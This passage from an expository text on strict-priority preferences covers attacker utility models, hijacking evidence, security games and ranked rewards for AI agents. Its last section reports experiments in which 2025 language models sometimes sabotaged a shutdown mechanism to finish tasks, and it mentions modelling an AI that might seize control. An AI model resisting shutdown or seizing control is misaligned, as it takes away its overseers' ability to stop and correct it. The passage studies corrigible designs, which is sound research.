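where π is the share of the time that the minority would submit under a policy of persecution. But his letters record only a ranking, and an average requires numbers. If the rulers' first aim is to raise money for the faith, the modeller can compare the average amounts raised. If a uniform society comes first, extra revenue can't make up for any loss of uniformity, and the formula doesn't apply.

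### The price of an attacker

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real person's preferences. An attacker has the utility function

U = H + 0.2·y/(y + 10),

where H is 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and y is peaceful income. Anyone who attacks gives up this income, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the chance of success is p, attacking is worth p and staying peaceful is worth 0.2·y/(y + 10). The attacker stays peaceful if income is above

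y* = 10p/(0.2 − p), for p < 0.2.

When p is 0.15, this price is 30. When p is 0.5, no income is enough, because attacking is worth 0.5 and the second term is always below 0.2. The attacker cannot be bribed at that chance of success, even though their utility function is continuous in income and assigns a finite value to every outcome.

The table shows how high income must be before each attacker stays peaceful. It compares this attacker with one whose utility is H + 0.005y and one who gives the attack strict priority.

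| Chance of success | H + 0.005y | H + 0.2y/(y + 10) | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.5 | No income is enough |
| 5% | 10 | 3.3 | No income is enough |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | No income is enough |
| 15% | 30 | 30 | No income is enough |
| 19% | 38 | 190 | No income is enough |
| 20% | 40 | No income is enough | No income is enough |
| 50% | 100 | No income is enough | No income is enough |

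If the second term has a ceiling of b, the attacker has no price whenever p is at least b. Without a ceiling, as in the weighted sum, the attacker always has a price, because income can add any amount of utility. This holds even if each extra unit of income is worth less than the last. With H + 0.05·ln(1 + y), for example, the price at a 50 percent chance of success is about 22,000.

The 0.2 in the bounded term determines which attacks no income can prevent, and the 10 determines how much income it takes to prevent each of the others. Replacing the 10 with 20 would double those amounts without changing which attacks no income can prevent.

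The example also shows why small inducements can fail. If an attack has a 0.18 chance of success, the price is 90. Raising the attacker's income from 20 to 40 increases the value of peace from 0.133 to 0.16, which is not enough to prevent the attack. If the chance of success is 0.15, the same rise is enough. A programme that raised incomes this much across a region would therefore stop only the people who were already close to their thresholds, and it could look like a failure if most potential attackers were far from theirs.

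A strict attacker attacks if there is any positive probability of achieving its first goal. If that probability is zero, attacking and staying peaceful tie on the first goal, so the attacker stays peaceful for the income.

### Punishment and defence

The example so far assumes that attacking always costs the attacker their peaceful income. Suppose instead that they lose it only with probability q, for instance because the police might catch them, and otherwise return to their old life. They then attack if

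p > q × 0.2·y/(y + 10).

With an income of 30, the right-hand side is 0.15q. The attacker then gives up plans with a chance of success below 15 percent if punishment is certain, but only those below 7.5 percent if the probability of punishment is one half. Losing everything lowers the attacker's utility by less than 0.2, so even certain punishment doesn't deter an attacker with a 50 percent chance of success.

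Punishment also works better on people with more to lose. An attacker with an income of 90 risks 0.18 of utility, while one with an income of 2 risks about 0.03. Impoverishing a whole population therefore weakens the threat of punishment, which supports Schnellenbach's argument against doing so.

A punishment could also be worse than losing all income, so the modeller has to set a floor on the utility from the second goal as well as a ceiling. If the second term is ln y, for example, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero. The attacker would then refuse any risk of being left with nothing, which gives strict priority to the second goal instead of the supreme aim.

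For a strict attacker, punishment directly affects only the choice between plans with the same chance of success. But it can matter indirectly, because a prisoner can't attack again. Suppose the attacker wants as many successes as possible. One plan has a 50 percent chance of success and ends in certain capture. Another has a 30 percent chance and lets the attacker escape and try once more at the same odds. The strict attacker chooses the second plan because it yields 0.6 successes on average, compared with 0.5 for the first. Accepting a lower chance of success to avoid capture is therefore evidence against strict priority only if the attacker has no prospect of another attempt.

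Better defences reduce p. Suppose that each of 100 attackers has a peaceful income of 40 and one opportunity to attack, and that new defences reduce the chance of success from 50 to 25 percent. Strict attackers and attackers with the bounded utility function all still attack, but the expected number of successes in each group falls from 50 to 25. If defences reduce the chance to 15 percent, the strict attackers still attack and succeed 15 times on average. The others all stop, because peace is worth 0.16 to them, slightly more than a 15 percent chance of success. Defence and bribery can thus work together on attackers with bounded utility. No offer was enough to stop them when the chance of success was 50 percent, but their existing income is enough at 15 percent.

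Defence works on strict attackers by making them fail, so it works even if they don't know about it. Taking away their resources has a similar effect, and according to Schnellenbach, Bernholz considers this the only reliable way to reduce terrorism. A defender can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by spreading important functions across several sites.

All these results depend on what the attacker counts as success. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses the official American definition of success, which requires hijackers to reach their destination without being killed or arrested on landing. The attacks of 11 September 2001 failed by that definition. If a group mainly wants publicity, an attempt that guards stop at the gate may still count as a success. Guards could then save many lives without much reducing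 the p that the group uses in its decision.

### Making peace more attractive

Some economists think governments rely too much on punishment and defence. In *How to Fight Terrorism*, Frey and Luechinger recommend raising the opportunity cost of terrorism, meaning the value of what a terrorist gives up. Unlike deterrence, this can benefit both sides. According to Schnellenbach, their proposals include better-paid peaceful work and a way for terrorists to pursue their goals through politics.

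Access to politics could influence even a strict attacker if it offered a better chance of achieving the first goal than violence did. Higher pay could not influence a strict attacker, and it would influence an attacker with a ceiling only when the chance of success was low enough.

For an organisation that divides a budget between attacks and other activities, the proposal could even backfire. Making peaceful activities cheaper makes attacks relatively more expensive, but it also lets the organisation afford more of everything. The organisation spends less on attacks only if it responds to the lower prices by spending more in total on peaceful activities.

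Suppose a group has a budget of 100, needs 60 units of food and shelter, and spends the rest on attacks. If every unit costs 1, it can buy 40 units of attacks. If aid halves the price of food and shelter, the group spends 30 on them and can buy 70 units of attacks. If better security instead doubles the price of attacks, the remaining 40 buys only 20 units. This group has the preferences of one of Congleton's zealots, who first meets a bounded need to survive and then pursues an unbounded duty to attack.

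This objection is weaker for people choosing between a peaceful career and a terrorist one, since a higher civilian wage means they give up more by choosing terrorism. The same policy could therefore draw recruits away from an organisation while leaving it with more money for each attack.

### Evidence from hijackings

Aircraft hijackings are a useful test because governments suddenly changed the risks to hijackers. In early 1973, the United States began to search all passengers and signed a treaty with Cuba that required both countries to extradite or punish hijackers. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts 124 hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972 and only 11 from 1973 to autumn 1976.

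Landes found that hijackings fell as the chances of arrest and prison rose and sentences became longer. He estimated that without the searches, and with the chance of arrest at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings after 1972. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost calculations use 60.) He got a similar result when he used the number of hijackings abroad to account for the possibility that hijacking was a worldwide fad.

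Most of these hijackers had no supreme aim. In 1969, 96 percent of them wanted to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. Later, 18 demanded a ransom and a parachute. Only the first of them got away with it, and the attempts stopped within about a year. This is good evidence that people with ordinary goals respond to risk, but not much evidence about whether people with a supreme aim do.

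Dugan and colleagues separated terrorist from non-terrorist hijackings, using data on more than 800 hijackings worldwide up to 1985. They classed a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. After American airports introduced metal detectors and more police in 1973, the rate of non-terrorist hijackings fell by about 63 percent, controlling for other factors. The estimated fall for terrorist hijackings was about 47 percent, but it was not statistically significant.

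The evidence is too weak to conclude that terrorists ignored the new measures. The study included only 123 terrorist hijackings, so the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. Dugan and colleagues note that the difference between the two groups only weakly supports the idea that terrorists respond less. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the metal detectors were.

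A clearer result would still not show whether terrorists' priorities are strict, because strict attackers also switch methods when another becomes more likely to succeed. If hijacking remains the best available method, a strict attacker will keep using it, and so will an attacker with a ceiling if the chance of success is still high enough.

The visibility of a defence may also matter. Dugan and colleagues found that an earlier tightening of passenger screening had no such effect on American flights, and they suggest that potential hijackers were less likely to notice it. An attacker with a ceiling stops only if they believe the chance of success has fallen, so a defence they do not know about can make an attempt fail but cannot deter it.

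### Evidence on poverty and payments

In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Krueger and Malečková found little sign that terrorists are more common among the poor, although it seems natural to expect this if potential terrorists weigh their cause against their income. In a December 2001 survey of 1,357 Palestinians, 87 percent of merchants, farmers and professionals supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 74 percent of the unemployed. Their earlier paper, *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), found that people in Lebanon who lived above the poverty line or had a secondary education were more likely to take part in the militant group Hezbollah.

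Bernholz's theory could explain these results, since a strict believer ignores income. But other explanations don't require strict priority. Educated people may care more about politics, or expect important positions if their side wins. Organisations also choose among volunteers. A Hamas leader told one interviewer that the group's biggest problem was the number of young men who wanted suicide missions. If organisations turn most applicants away and prefer the educated, attackers may be better off than others who would be willing to attack. Krueger and Malečková add that their data are often incomplete, and that the lack of a correlation doesn't prove that poverty has no effect.

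Payments to attackers' families seem to offer a more direct test. Militant organisations usually gave the family of a Palestinian suicide bomber $3,000 to $5,000, and Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq reportedly raised its payment to $25,000 in 2002. Krueger found no evidence that suicide attacks decreased shortly after the government fell in 2003.

In the illustration, an attacker with an income of 40 and a 15 percent chance of success stays peaceful, because peace is worth 0.16 and attacking 0.15. If the attacker values money for their family as much as their own income, a family payment of 1 unit raises the value of attacking to about 0.168, so they attack. For a strict attacker, the payment would only break ties. But if organisations had more volunteers than missions, ending the payments could discourage many people without reducing the number of attacks. The lack of a visible effect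 is therefore weak evidence for strict priority.

Income may instead affect who attacks. *Economic conditions and the quality of suicide terrorism* examined all Palestinian suicide terrorists who acted against Israeli targets from 2000 to 2006 and found that economic conditions correlated with the attackers' characteristics and targets. When jobs are scarce, organisations can recruit abler and better-educated people and send them on more complex missions.

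An attacker with a ceiling would behave this way. Suppose a skilled person has an income of 40 and a 15 percent chance of succeeding in an attack, and an unskilled person has an income of 8 and a 5 percent chance. Both stay peaceful because their incomes are above the thresholds below which they would attack, which are 30 and 3.3. If a recession halves their incomes to 20 and 4, the skilled person becomes willing to attack and the unskilled person does not. An organisation with a fixed number of missions would then carry out the same number of attacks but succeed more often.

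## Solving games in which a player has strict priorities

An attacker's chance of success usually depends on the defender, who chooses defences with the attacker in mind. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that no player would gain by changing only its own. The players often have to randomise, since an attacker can easily avoid a guard who always watches the same gate. A strategy that randomises between actions is called mixed, and one that does not is called pure. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, if each player maximises expected utility.

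The theorem doesn't extend to players with strict priorities. A player will mix two actions only if it is indifferent between them, and a player with strict priorities is indifferent only between actions that tie on every goal.

### A game without an equilibrium

*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022) discusses a small game, found by Vincent Bürgin and colleagues, that has no equilibrium. The game can be read as one in which an attacker chooses one of two gates and a defender can guard only one. In each cell below, the first figure is the chance of severe damage and the second is the chance of moderate damage.

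| | Guard south | Guard north |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 50%, 20% | 10%, 30% |
| Attack south | 10%, 10% | 50%, 20% |

The attacker maximises the chance of severe damage and breaks ties by maximising the chance of moderate damage. The defender minimises the same two chances in the same order of priority.

Any equilibrium of this game must also be an equilibrium for severe damage alone, because a player that could gain on its first goal would do so regardless of the effect on its second. For severe damage alone, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each gate half the time, which gives an attack on either gate a 30 percent chance of severe damage. But the chance of moderate damage is then 25 percent at the north gate and 15 percent at the south, so the attacker prefers to attack the north gate every time. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

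Nash's proof fails here because the attacker's best reply jumps. Suppose the defender guards the north gate with probability g. If g is even slightly above one half, the attacker's best reply is to go south, but at exactly one half its only best reply is to go north. The proof needs a reply that is best for every g just above one half to remain a best reply at one half. That would hold for an attacker that cared only about severe damage, because it would be indifferent between the gates at that point. Each chance in the table varies smoothly with g, so the jump comes only from the attacker's ranking.

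*Endogenous games with goals* (2013) gives another proof that such games can lack an equilibrium. It also concludes that a game without an equilibrium cannot be rewritten with single numbers as payoffs, because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever payoffs take that form.

### When an equilibrium exists

In *Distribution-Valued Games*, Bürgin (2021) determined which two-player games avoid the problem. Pure equilibria usually avoid it, because the lower goals don't matter if any player who deviated would do strictly worse on its top goal.

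A mixed equilibrium on the top goal remains an equilibrium when lower goals are added only if the same strategies are also an equilibrium for every lower goal among the actions that the players mix. In the gate game, this would be true if the chance of moderate damage were 20 percent in every cell. Actions that do worse on the top goal don't matter, so the attacker would not break a fence if doing so always caused moderate damage but never severe damage.

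Random payoffs almost never produce such agreement between goals. Bürgin proves that if all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the chance of a mixed equilibrium is zero. The game then has an equilibrium only if the game played for the top goal alone has a pure one. When two players have two actions each, there are 16 equally likely patterns of best replies on the top goal. The replies form a cycle in two of them, so one random game in eight has no equilibrium.

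Security games are more vulnerable than this figure suggests, because their structure makes the players' best replies cycle. When the defender moves to guard the gate under attack, the attacker does better by switching to an unguarded one, and the defender then wants to move again.

### Lexicographic Nash equilibrium

Rass, König and colleagues (2021), in *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders*, respond by changing the definition of equilibrium. In a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, a player may be able to gain on one goal by deviating, but the opponent then has a reply that leaves the deviating player worse off on a more important goal. (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, use the same name for an equilibrium among players with ranked beliefs.)

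In the gate game, choosing each gate half the time meets this definition. An attacker that always goes north raises the chance of moderate damage from 20 to 25 percent, but the defender can then cut the chance of severe damage from 30 to 10 percent by always guarding the north gate. A defender who always guards the south gate to reduce moderate damage runs a similar risk.

Rass and colleagues argue that a real opponent will notice a deviation and react. This is reasonable for patrols and repeated break-ins, but someone who attacks only once faces no later round. The concept is therefore more useful as advice to a defender than as a prediction of a single attack. Guarding each gate half the time keeps the chance of severe damage at 30 percent whatever the attacker does, even if the strategies don't form an equilibrium.

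*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* also describes the concept as a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Its formula for best replies, taken literally, gives ordinary lexicographic best replies, and the gate game shows that such a pair need not exist. The existence proof works only if each player must choose among strategies that are already in equilibrium for the more important goals. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's set of these strategies is convex, so the players can play the next game within these sets, but in other games the sets may not be convex.

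### Computing it

Solving a two-player zero-sum game takes only one linear program per goal. Let xᵢ be the probability that the defender takes action i. Let aᵢⱼ be the chance of severe damage, and bᵢⱼ the chance of moderate damage, when the defender takes action i and the attacker takes action j. The xᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

1. Minimise v, subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ v for every j. Call the result v₁.
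2. Minimise w, subject to Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ w and Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ v₁ for every j.

Each further goal is handled by another program that takes the earlier guarantees as constraints. In the gate game, the first program gives v₁ = 0.3 and leaves the defender only one strategy, so the second program does not change that strategy. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and an existing R package carries out the procedure.

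The second program's solution can be too cautious, because it protects against actions that a strict attacker would never take. Suppose an attacker whose first priority is harming people can target either people or property, and targeting people is certain to harm them. Under the first of two building layouts, property damage is 0 if the attacker targets people and 5 if the attacker targets property. Under the second, it is 1 in both cases. The attacker will target people, so the defender should choose the first layout and suffer no property damage. The program's solution is the second layout, because its worst-case damage is 1 instead of 5. That caution makes sense only if the defender is unsure of the attacker's priorities.

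Rass and colleagues recommend ranked goals partly because practitioners find it easier to say which goal matters more than to assign weights. A weight can still help with the calculation: in the gate game, minimising v + εw gives the same strategy as the two programs for every ε below 4. Here v and w are separate guarantees, each against its own worst case, so minimising their weighted sum is different from adding the two payoffs in every cell and solving the resulting game.

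Games that are not zero-sum, or that have more than two players, are harder to solve. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) treats each player's choice as nested optimisation problems, and *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (2026) proposes a more tractable formulation.

### Learning by repeated play

Another way to solve a game is to simulate players who learn. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the mix of actions its opponent has used so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games with ordinary payoffs, the frequencies of the players' actions approach an equilibrium.

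*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* reports a zero-sum game in which this fails. The table shows the defender's approximate losses.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 1 |

If both players care about the average loss, the defender plays row 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 2.6 on average. The paper replaces each number in the matrix with a narrow range of possible losses and has the defender minimise the chance of the largest losses, considering smaller ones only to break ties. The attacker maximises these chances in the same order. In fictitious play, the defender soon gets stuck playing one row.

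A single early round can cause this. Suppose the players begin with row 1 and column 2. The defender's record now includes column 2, so row 1 seems to have some chance of a loss near 5 and row 2 none. The defender therefore plays row 2 in every later round, however small that chance becomes. The attacker's record includes row 1, so the attacker keeps playing column 2, the only column that seems to offer a chance of a loss near 5. The defender then loses about 1 per round, although the attacker could raise this to 3 by switching columns.

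Row 2 is the right choice for a defender who will accept no avoidable chance of a loss near 5, although the paper calls this result implausible. It looks wrong only when judged by average losses. Ranking the largest losses first changes the defender's preferences, so a modeller who wants to add uncertainty to average losses should not do it. Under this ranking, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so the fact that play settles down is not evidence of one.

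In the gate game, fictitious play approaches equal frequencies. The first goal decides every round except when the record is exactly tied, so Robinson's theorem applies to that goal. The result is a lexicographic Nash equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The paper recommends linear programming over fictitious play for finite games.

### Defenders who commit first

Many defenders set a policy that attackers can observe before acting. The usual solution is then a leader–follower equilibrium, in which the defender chooses the best policy given how the attacker will respond.

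The gate game has such a solution. The defender guards each gate half the time, and the attacker, who knows the frequencies but not where the guard is today, always goes north. The chance of severe damage is 30 percent, and any other guarding policy would raise it.

If the defender guarded the north gate 50.1 percent of the time, the attacker would go south. This would cut the chance of moderate damage from 25 to about 15 percent and raise the chance of severe damage from 30 to 30.04 percent. A defender with strict priorities would refuse this trade, but many real defenders would accept it, which is a reason to check whether their priorities are strict.

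Models of this kind often assume that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. The modeller can't assume this when the attacker has ranked goals, because the attacker breaks ties using its own next goal.

De Nittis and Gatti (2020), in *Strategic monitor placement against malicious flows*, use leader–follower equilibrium for a defender who places monitors in a network, such as a city or a social network. The defender wants above all to keep certain targets intact, and only then to limit the number of other targets damaged. De Nittis and Gatti prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an exact solution may take exponentially long in the worst case. But with suitable optimisations, their exact algorithm works efficiently on networks of 10,000 nodes.

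### Harming the opponent as a second goal

In *Games with Secure Equilibria*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski study players that first maximise their own payoff and then minimise their opponent's. A Nash equilibrium is secure if it is also an equilibrium for these ranked goals. The lexicographic nihilist in Schnellenbach's model ranks the goals in the opposite order and would give up its own payoff to do harm.

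The concept of secure equilibrium comes from the verification of systems with several components. Requiring each component to work no matter what the others do is often too strict. Engineers can instead prove that each component meets its specification as long as the others meet theirs. A secure equilibrium acts like an enforceable contract, because neither player can harm the other without also harming itself.

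*Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin, 2014) gives a simple example. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (4,4), where player 1's payoff is listed first, or let player 2 choose between (4,3) and (3,2). If player 2 plans to choose (4,3), player 1 gets 4 either way, so ending the game is part of a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is not secure, because player 1 could reduce player 2's payoff to 3 without lowering its own by letting player 2 choose. If player 2 plans to choose (3,2) instead, player 1 would get only 3 by letting it choose, and ending the game at (4,4) is secure.

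The secure outcome (4,4) depends on a threat that player 2 would regret carrying out, because it would get 2 instead of 3. If player 2 can't commit to the threat, it will choose (4,3), and player 1 will let it. A modeller can exclude such threats by requiring each player's plan to be optimal at every point in the game, a condition called subgame perfection. But *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) points out that some games have no equilibrium that meets this condition.

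Secure equilibria exist much more widely than equilibria in games like the one with the gates. Bruyère and colleagues prove that they exist in a large class of two-player games on finite networks, including those whose payoffs are long-run averages or discounted sums. The players take turns and see every earlier move, so they don't need to randomise, and no equilibrium depends on a player being indifferent. For similar games in which each player simply wins or loses, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that there may be several Nash equilibria but always a unique best pair of payoffs from a secure equilibrium.

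### Equilibria of nearby continuous games

A continuous approximation restores existence, because Nash's theorem applies again. In the gate game, let each player's payoff depend on the chance of severe damage plus ε times the chance of moderate damage. For small ε, the only equilibrium is for the attacker to go north, and for the defender to guard the north gate, with probability

1/2 + ε/8.

With ε = 0.01, this is 50.125 percent. Guarding the north gate slightly more exactly offsets the attacker's reason for preferring it. The formula also works for an infinitesimal ε, but no guard could follow a schedule that differs infinitesimally from one half.

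As ε goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches a probability of one half for each gate, which is not an equilibrium of the lexicographic game. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, call such a point a limit Nash equilibrium, meaning a limit of equilibria of nearby games with continuous preferences. They show that every Nash equilibrium of a lexicographic game is a limit Nash equilibrium, but that not every limit Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the lexicographic game.

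If the attacker's priority is a very large but finite weight, the limit is a good prediction, and the lack of an equilibrium comes from modelling the weight as infinite. Even an attacker with strict priorities could exploit the tie only if it knew the defender's frequencies exactly.

Strict priority can also make a model's conclusions too strong. *Language, Meaning, and Games* (Heller 2014) examines a result by Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull about players who exchange messages before choosing one of three actions. If both choose the same action, each earns 3, 2 or 1, depending on the action. Otherwise they earn nothing. Demichelis and Weibull assumed that players dislike lying, but that this affects their choices only when payoffs are tied. They concluded that only the outcome that pays 3 is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that a small group of players who behave differently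 cannot displace it.

Heller shows that a small but continuous cost of lying doesn't lead to this conclusion. Suppose players send four messages equally often, then choose the action that pays 1 if their messages match and the one that pays 2 if they don't, earning 1.75 on average. If players used their dislike of lying only to break ties, they would avoid every message that involved more lying than another, and the convention would collapse. With a small cost ε, they send those messages slightly less often, which makes a match less likely and compensates for the cost. The convention remains stable for every small enough ε. A lexicographic dislike of a message that is slightly harder to pronounce would produce the same result as a lexicographic dislike of lying, so the result has little to do with honesty.

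### The order of the limits

In evolutionary models, the answer can depend on which small quantity shrinks first. In an example that Heller adapts from Swinkels and Samuelson, strategy a always earns 1. Strategy b earns 1 against a and 0 against itself, but has an advantage of 1 on the second goal. Suppose that a fraction μ of a population plays b and the rest play a. With a weight of ε on the second goal, a player using a earns 1 and one using b earns

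1 − μ + ε

on average. Strategy b therefore spreads if μ is less than ε and declines if μ is greater.

Whether b can invade depends on the order of the limits, since it always can if the modeller fixes ε and lets μ go to zero, but never can if the modeller fixes μ and lets ε go to zero. In the lexicographic game, a is not an equilibrium strategy, because b ties with it on the first goal and beats it on the second. But a is a limit Nash equilibrium, since the nearby games have equilibria in which a fraction ε of players choose b.

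A population can even settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Heller describes a game in which hawks earn 3 against doves and 0 against other hawks, while doves earn 1 against hawks and 2 against other doves. Everyone prefers to be a hawk when the payoffs tie. With equal numbers of each, both types earn 1.5, so every dove would like to switch. But if some do, hawks earn less than doves and the number of hawks falls again. The population therefore stays close to an even split, although the lexicographic game has no symmetric equilibrium.

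### What to check

The modeller should first solve the game for the top goal alone. If the solution is pure and each player would strictly lose by deviating, it also solves the full game. If the players mix, the modeller should compare each player's mixed actions on the next goal. If those actions differ, as they do in the gate game (25 versus 15 percent), the player would abandon the mixture. Software may still return an answer in this case, so the answer is worth testing against every pure deviation, one goal at a time.

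The choice of solution depends on what the players can observe. A leader–follower equilibrium suits a published patrol policy. If the defender knows little about the attacker, the linear programs give a guarantee. For a one-off attack in which neither side sees the other's plans, the limit of continuous games is usually the more believable prediction, but the modeller should call it a limit, not an equilibrium of the strict game.

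Finally, the modeller should replace the strict priority with a small weight ε and solve the game again for at least two values of ε. If an important conclusion holds only when the priority is exactly strict, as with the dislike of lying, the modeller needs direct evidence that the players' priorities are strict. If the model also contains a small rate of mistakes or of unusual players, the modeller should try values of ε both above and below that rate.

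## Strict priorities and bounded utility in models of AI agents

Research on AI uses strict priorities in two ways. Some researchers want to build agents that put safety strictly above their other goals. Others treat an AI as a possible adversary and ask what offer would keep it from seizing control. The answer depends on whether the AI's utility has an upper bound and whether the AI ranks control above everything else.

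### Rewards for sequences of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. According to the "reward hypothesis", any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward.

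Shakerinava and colleagues work out which goals don't fit this hypothesis. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are sequences of events, such as delivering a parcel or hitting a wall. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, drop continuity, and add an axiom called Memorylessness, under which an event either leaves the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes the agent indifferent among all of them. In the second case, the event is terminal.

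Hausner's theorem then gives a list of utilities instead of a single one, and the list has the form

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here e is the first event, τ is the sequence that follows it, and r(e) is a list of rewards, one for each goal. Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. Its diagonal entries are positive and the entries above the diagonal are zero, except for a terminal event, where every entry is zero. The value of a higher goal can therefore affect the total for a lower one, but not the reverse. A different axiom, about the timing of events, gives the simpler form r(e) + γu(τ), with one discount factor γ for all goals.

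The formula becomes more concrete when there is one kind of disaster and the agent satisfies Safety First, the axiom that makes any risk of disaster worse than none. Two utilities are then enough. The first, u₁, is minus the probability of disaster. The second, u₂, is the expected reward, counting a sequence that ends in disaster as 0. If e is a safe event that doesn't end the process, u₁ stays the same and

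u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ).

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 5 now and then faces a future with a 10 percent chance of disaster and an expected reward of 9. Without discounting, its utilities are −0.1 for disaster and 0.9 × 5 + 9 = 13.5 for reward. The first reward adds only 4.5 because a later disaster would cancel it. The axioms treat all sequences that end in disaster as equally bad, whatever the robot achieved beforehand. A disaster a thousand steps away counts as much as one at the next step. A designer who thinks that some disasters are worse than others, or that later ones are less bad, needs a different model.

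With ranked rewards, as with a single reward, every finite problem has a policy that is best from every starting state and doesn't randomise. The proof assumes that every goal has a discount factor below 1, which isn't true of the safety goal in the formula above. But if the task has a fixed number of steps, the designer can still find such a policy by working backwards from the last step.

Constrained Markov decision processes, a common alternative, lack this feature. They maximise reward subject to a limit on risk. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of disaster, and a robot can take a safe route with no reward or a route with a 2 percent risk and a reward of 10. The best policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, which gives a risk of exactly 1 percent and an average reward of 5. A lexicographic robot always takes the safe route. If every route carried some risk, it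 would take the least risky one. A constrained robot with a risk limit of zero would then have no permitted route.

### When a single reward is enough

No single reward can represent a Safety First agent in every environment, because the agent violates continuity. But Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward may suffice when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. A finite problem has finitely many policies that don't randomise, so a large enough weight on safety reproduces the lexicographic choice, as it does for any finite menu. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this fact in a proof, calculating a whole-number weight from the problem's data and showing that the weighted sum has exactly the same solutions as the lexicographic problem.

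A designer who must choose the reward before knowing the environment has no such guarantee. A weight large enough for one set of options can be too small for another, while two ranked rewards would work for both sets.

Designers still experiment with ranked rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns separate estimates for breaking norms and for earning reward. It first minimises the expected number of violations, then non-compliance with norms it regards as defeated, and only then maximises reward. Because it minimises the expected number of violations, it prefers an 80 percent chance of one violation (0.8 expected) to a 30 percent chance of three (0.9 expected). An agent that minimised the chance of any violation would prefer the 30 percent chance of three.

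A reward can also be called "lexicographic" without being so. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and scores them on five primary criteria and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, primary and secondary. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore gets 7, while an idea that meets all nine gets 5. A strict priority for the primary criteria would rank the second idea higher.

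Ranked goals can also be harder to learn. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It bounds the agent's regret, meaning the reward lost by not knowing the best option from the start. For the i-th goal the bound contains the factor

1 + w + … + wⁱ⁻¹,

where w reflects how strongly the higher goals affect learning about the lower ones. If w is 0, the ranking adds nothing to the bound. If w is 2, the factor for the fourth goal is 15.

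### A shutdown instruction above every task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon apply strict priority to a single instruction. They want a robot that shuts down when a person tells it to, neither stops people from pressing its shutdown button nor causes them to press it, and otherwise does its job well. They cite experiments in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of tasks.

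In their model, the robot chooses whether to shut down and which task to carry out. It should never block a shutdown that the person has ordered or cause one that the person hasn't ordered. Its ranking of tasks should not depend on whether it shuts down, and vice versa.

1. The independence of the two rankings makes utility a sum of two parts, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task.
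2. The robot can meet the other two conditions only if the first part depends on the person's instruction. It could, for example, receive a bonus γ for obeying, whichever instruction the person gives.
3. The bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough.
4. With two such tasks, disobeying could gain the robot 20, so the bonus is too small. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks.
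5. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because ∞ + 3 and ∞ + 8 are equal. The robot would obey but couldn't tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one.
6. A lexicographic utility solves both problems. Its first level is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and its second level is the total value of the tasks.

The fourth step assumes that the value of tasks adds up without limit. If S ≥ 0 is the total, the robot could maximise the bonus plus S/(1 + S). A bonus of 1 would be enough for any number of tasks, for the same reason that n + y/(1 + y) represents a lexicographic ranking exactly when the first good comes in whole units. In this model each option either obeys the instruction or doesn't, so the bounded function ranks the options as the lexicographic utility does. The title's claim that safety "requires" non-Archimedean utilities is therefore too strong. The two approaches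 differ only when the robot's choices affect the probability that it will obey.

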